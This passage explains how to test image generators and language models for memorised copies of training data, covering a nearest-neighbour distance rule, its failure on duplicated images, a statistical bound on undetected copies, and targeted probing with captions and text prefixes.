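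The only direct check is to compare the output with the training data, but even this can miss copies. The distance rule fails to detect copies of duplicated images because the nearest and second-nearest training images are then equally close, so duplicates have to be removed before the test as well as before training. Even if none of 32,768 generated pictures is a copy, the true rate could be as high as about 0.009% (with 95% confidence), or roughly 900 copies in 10 million pictures. Random sampling may also miss copies that appear only in response to a particular request. It therefore makes sense to test an image generator that takes written prompts with the captions of the most frequently duplicated pictures, and to give a language model the opening words of sensitive training passages and check whether it continues them word for word.
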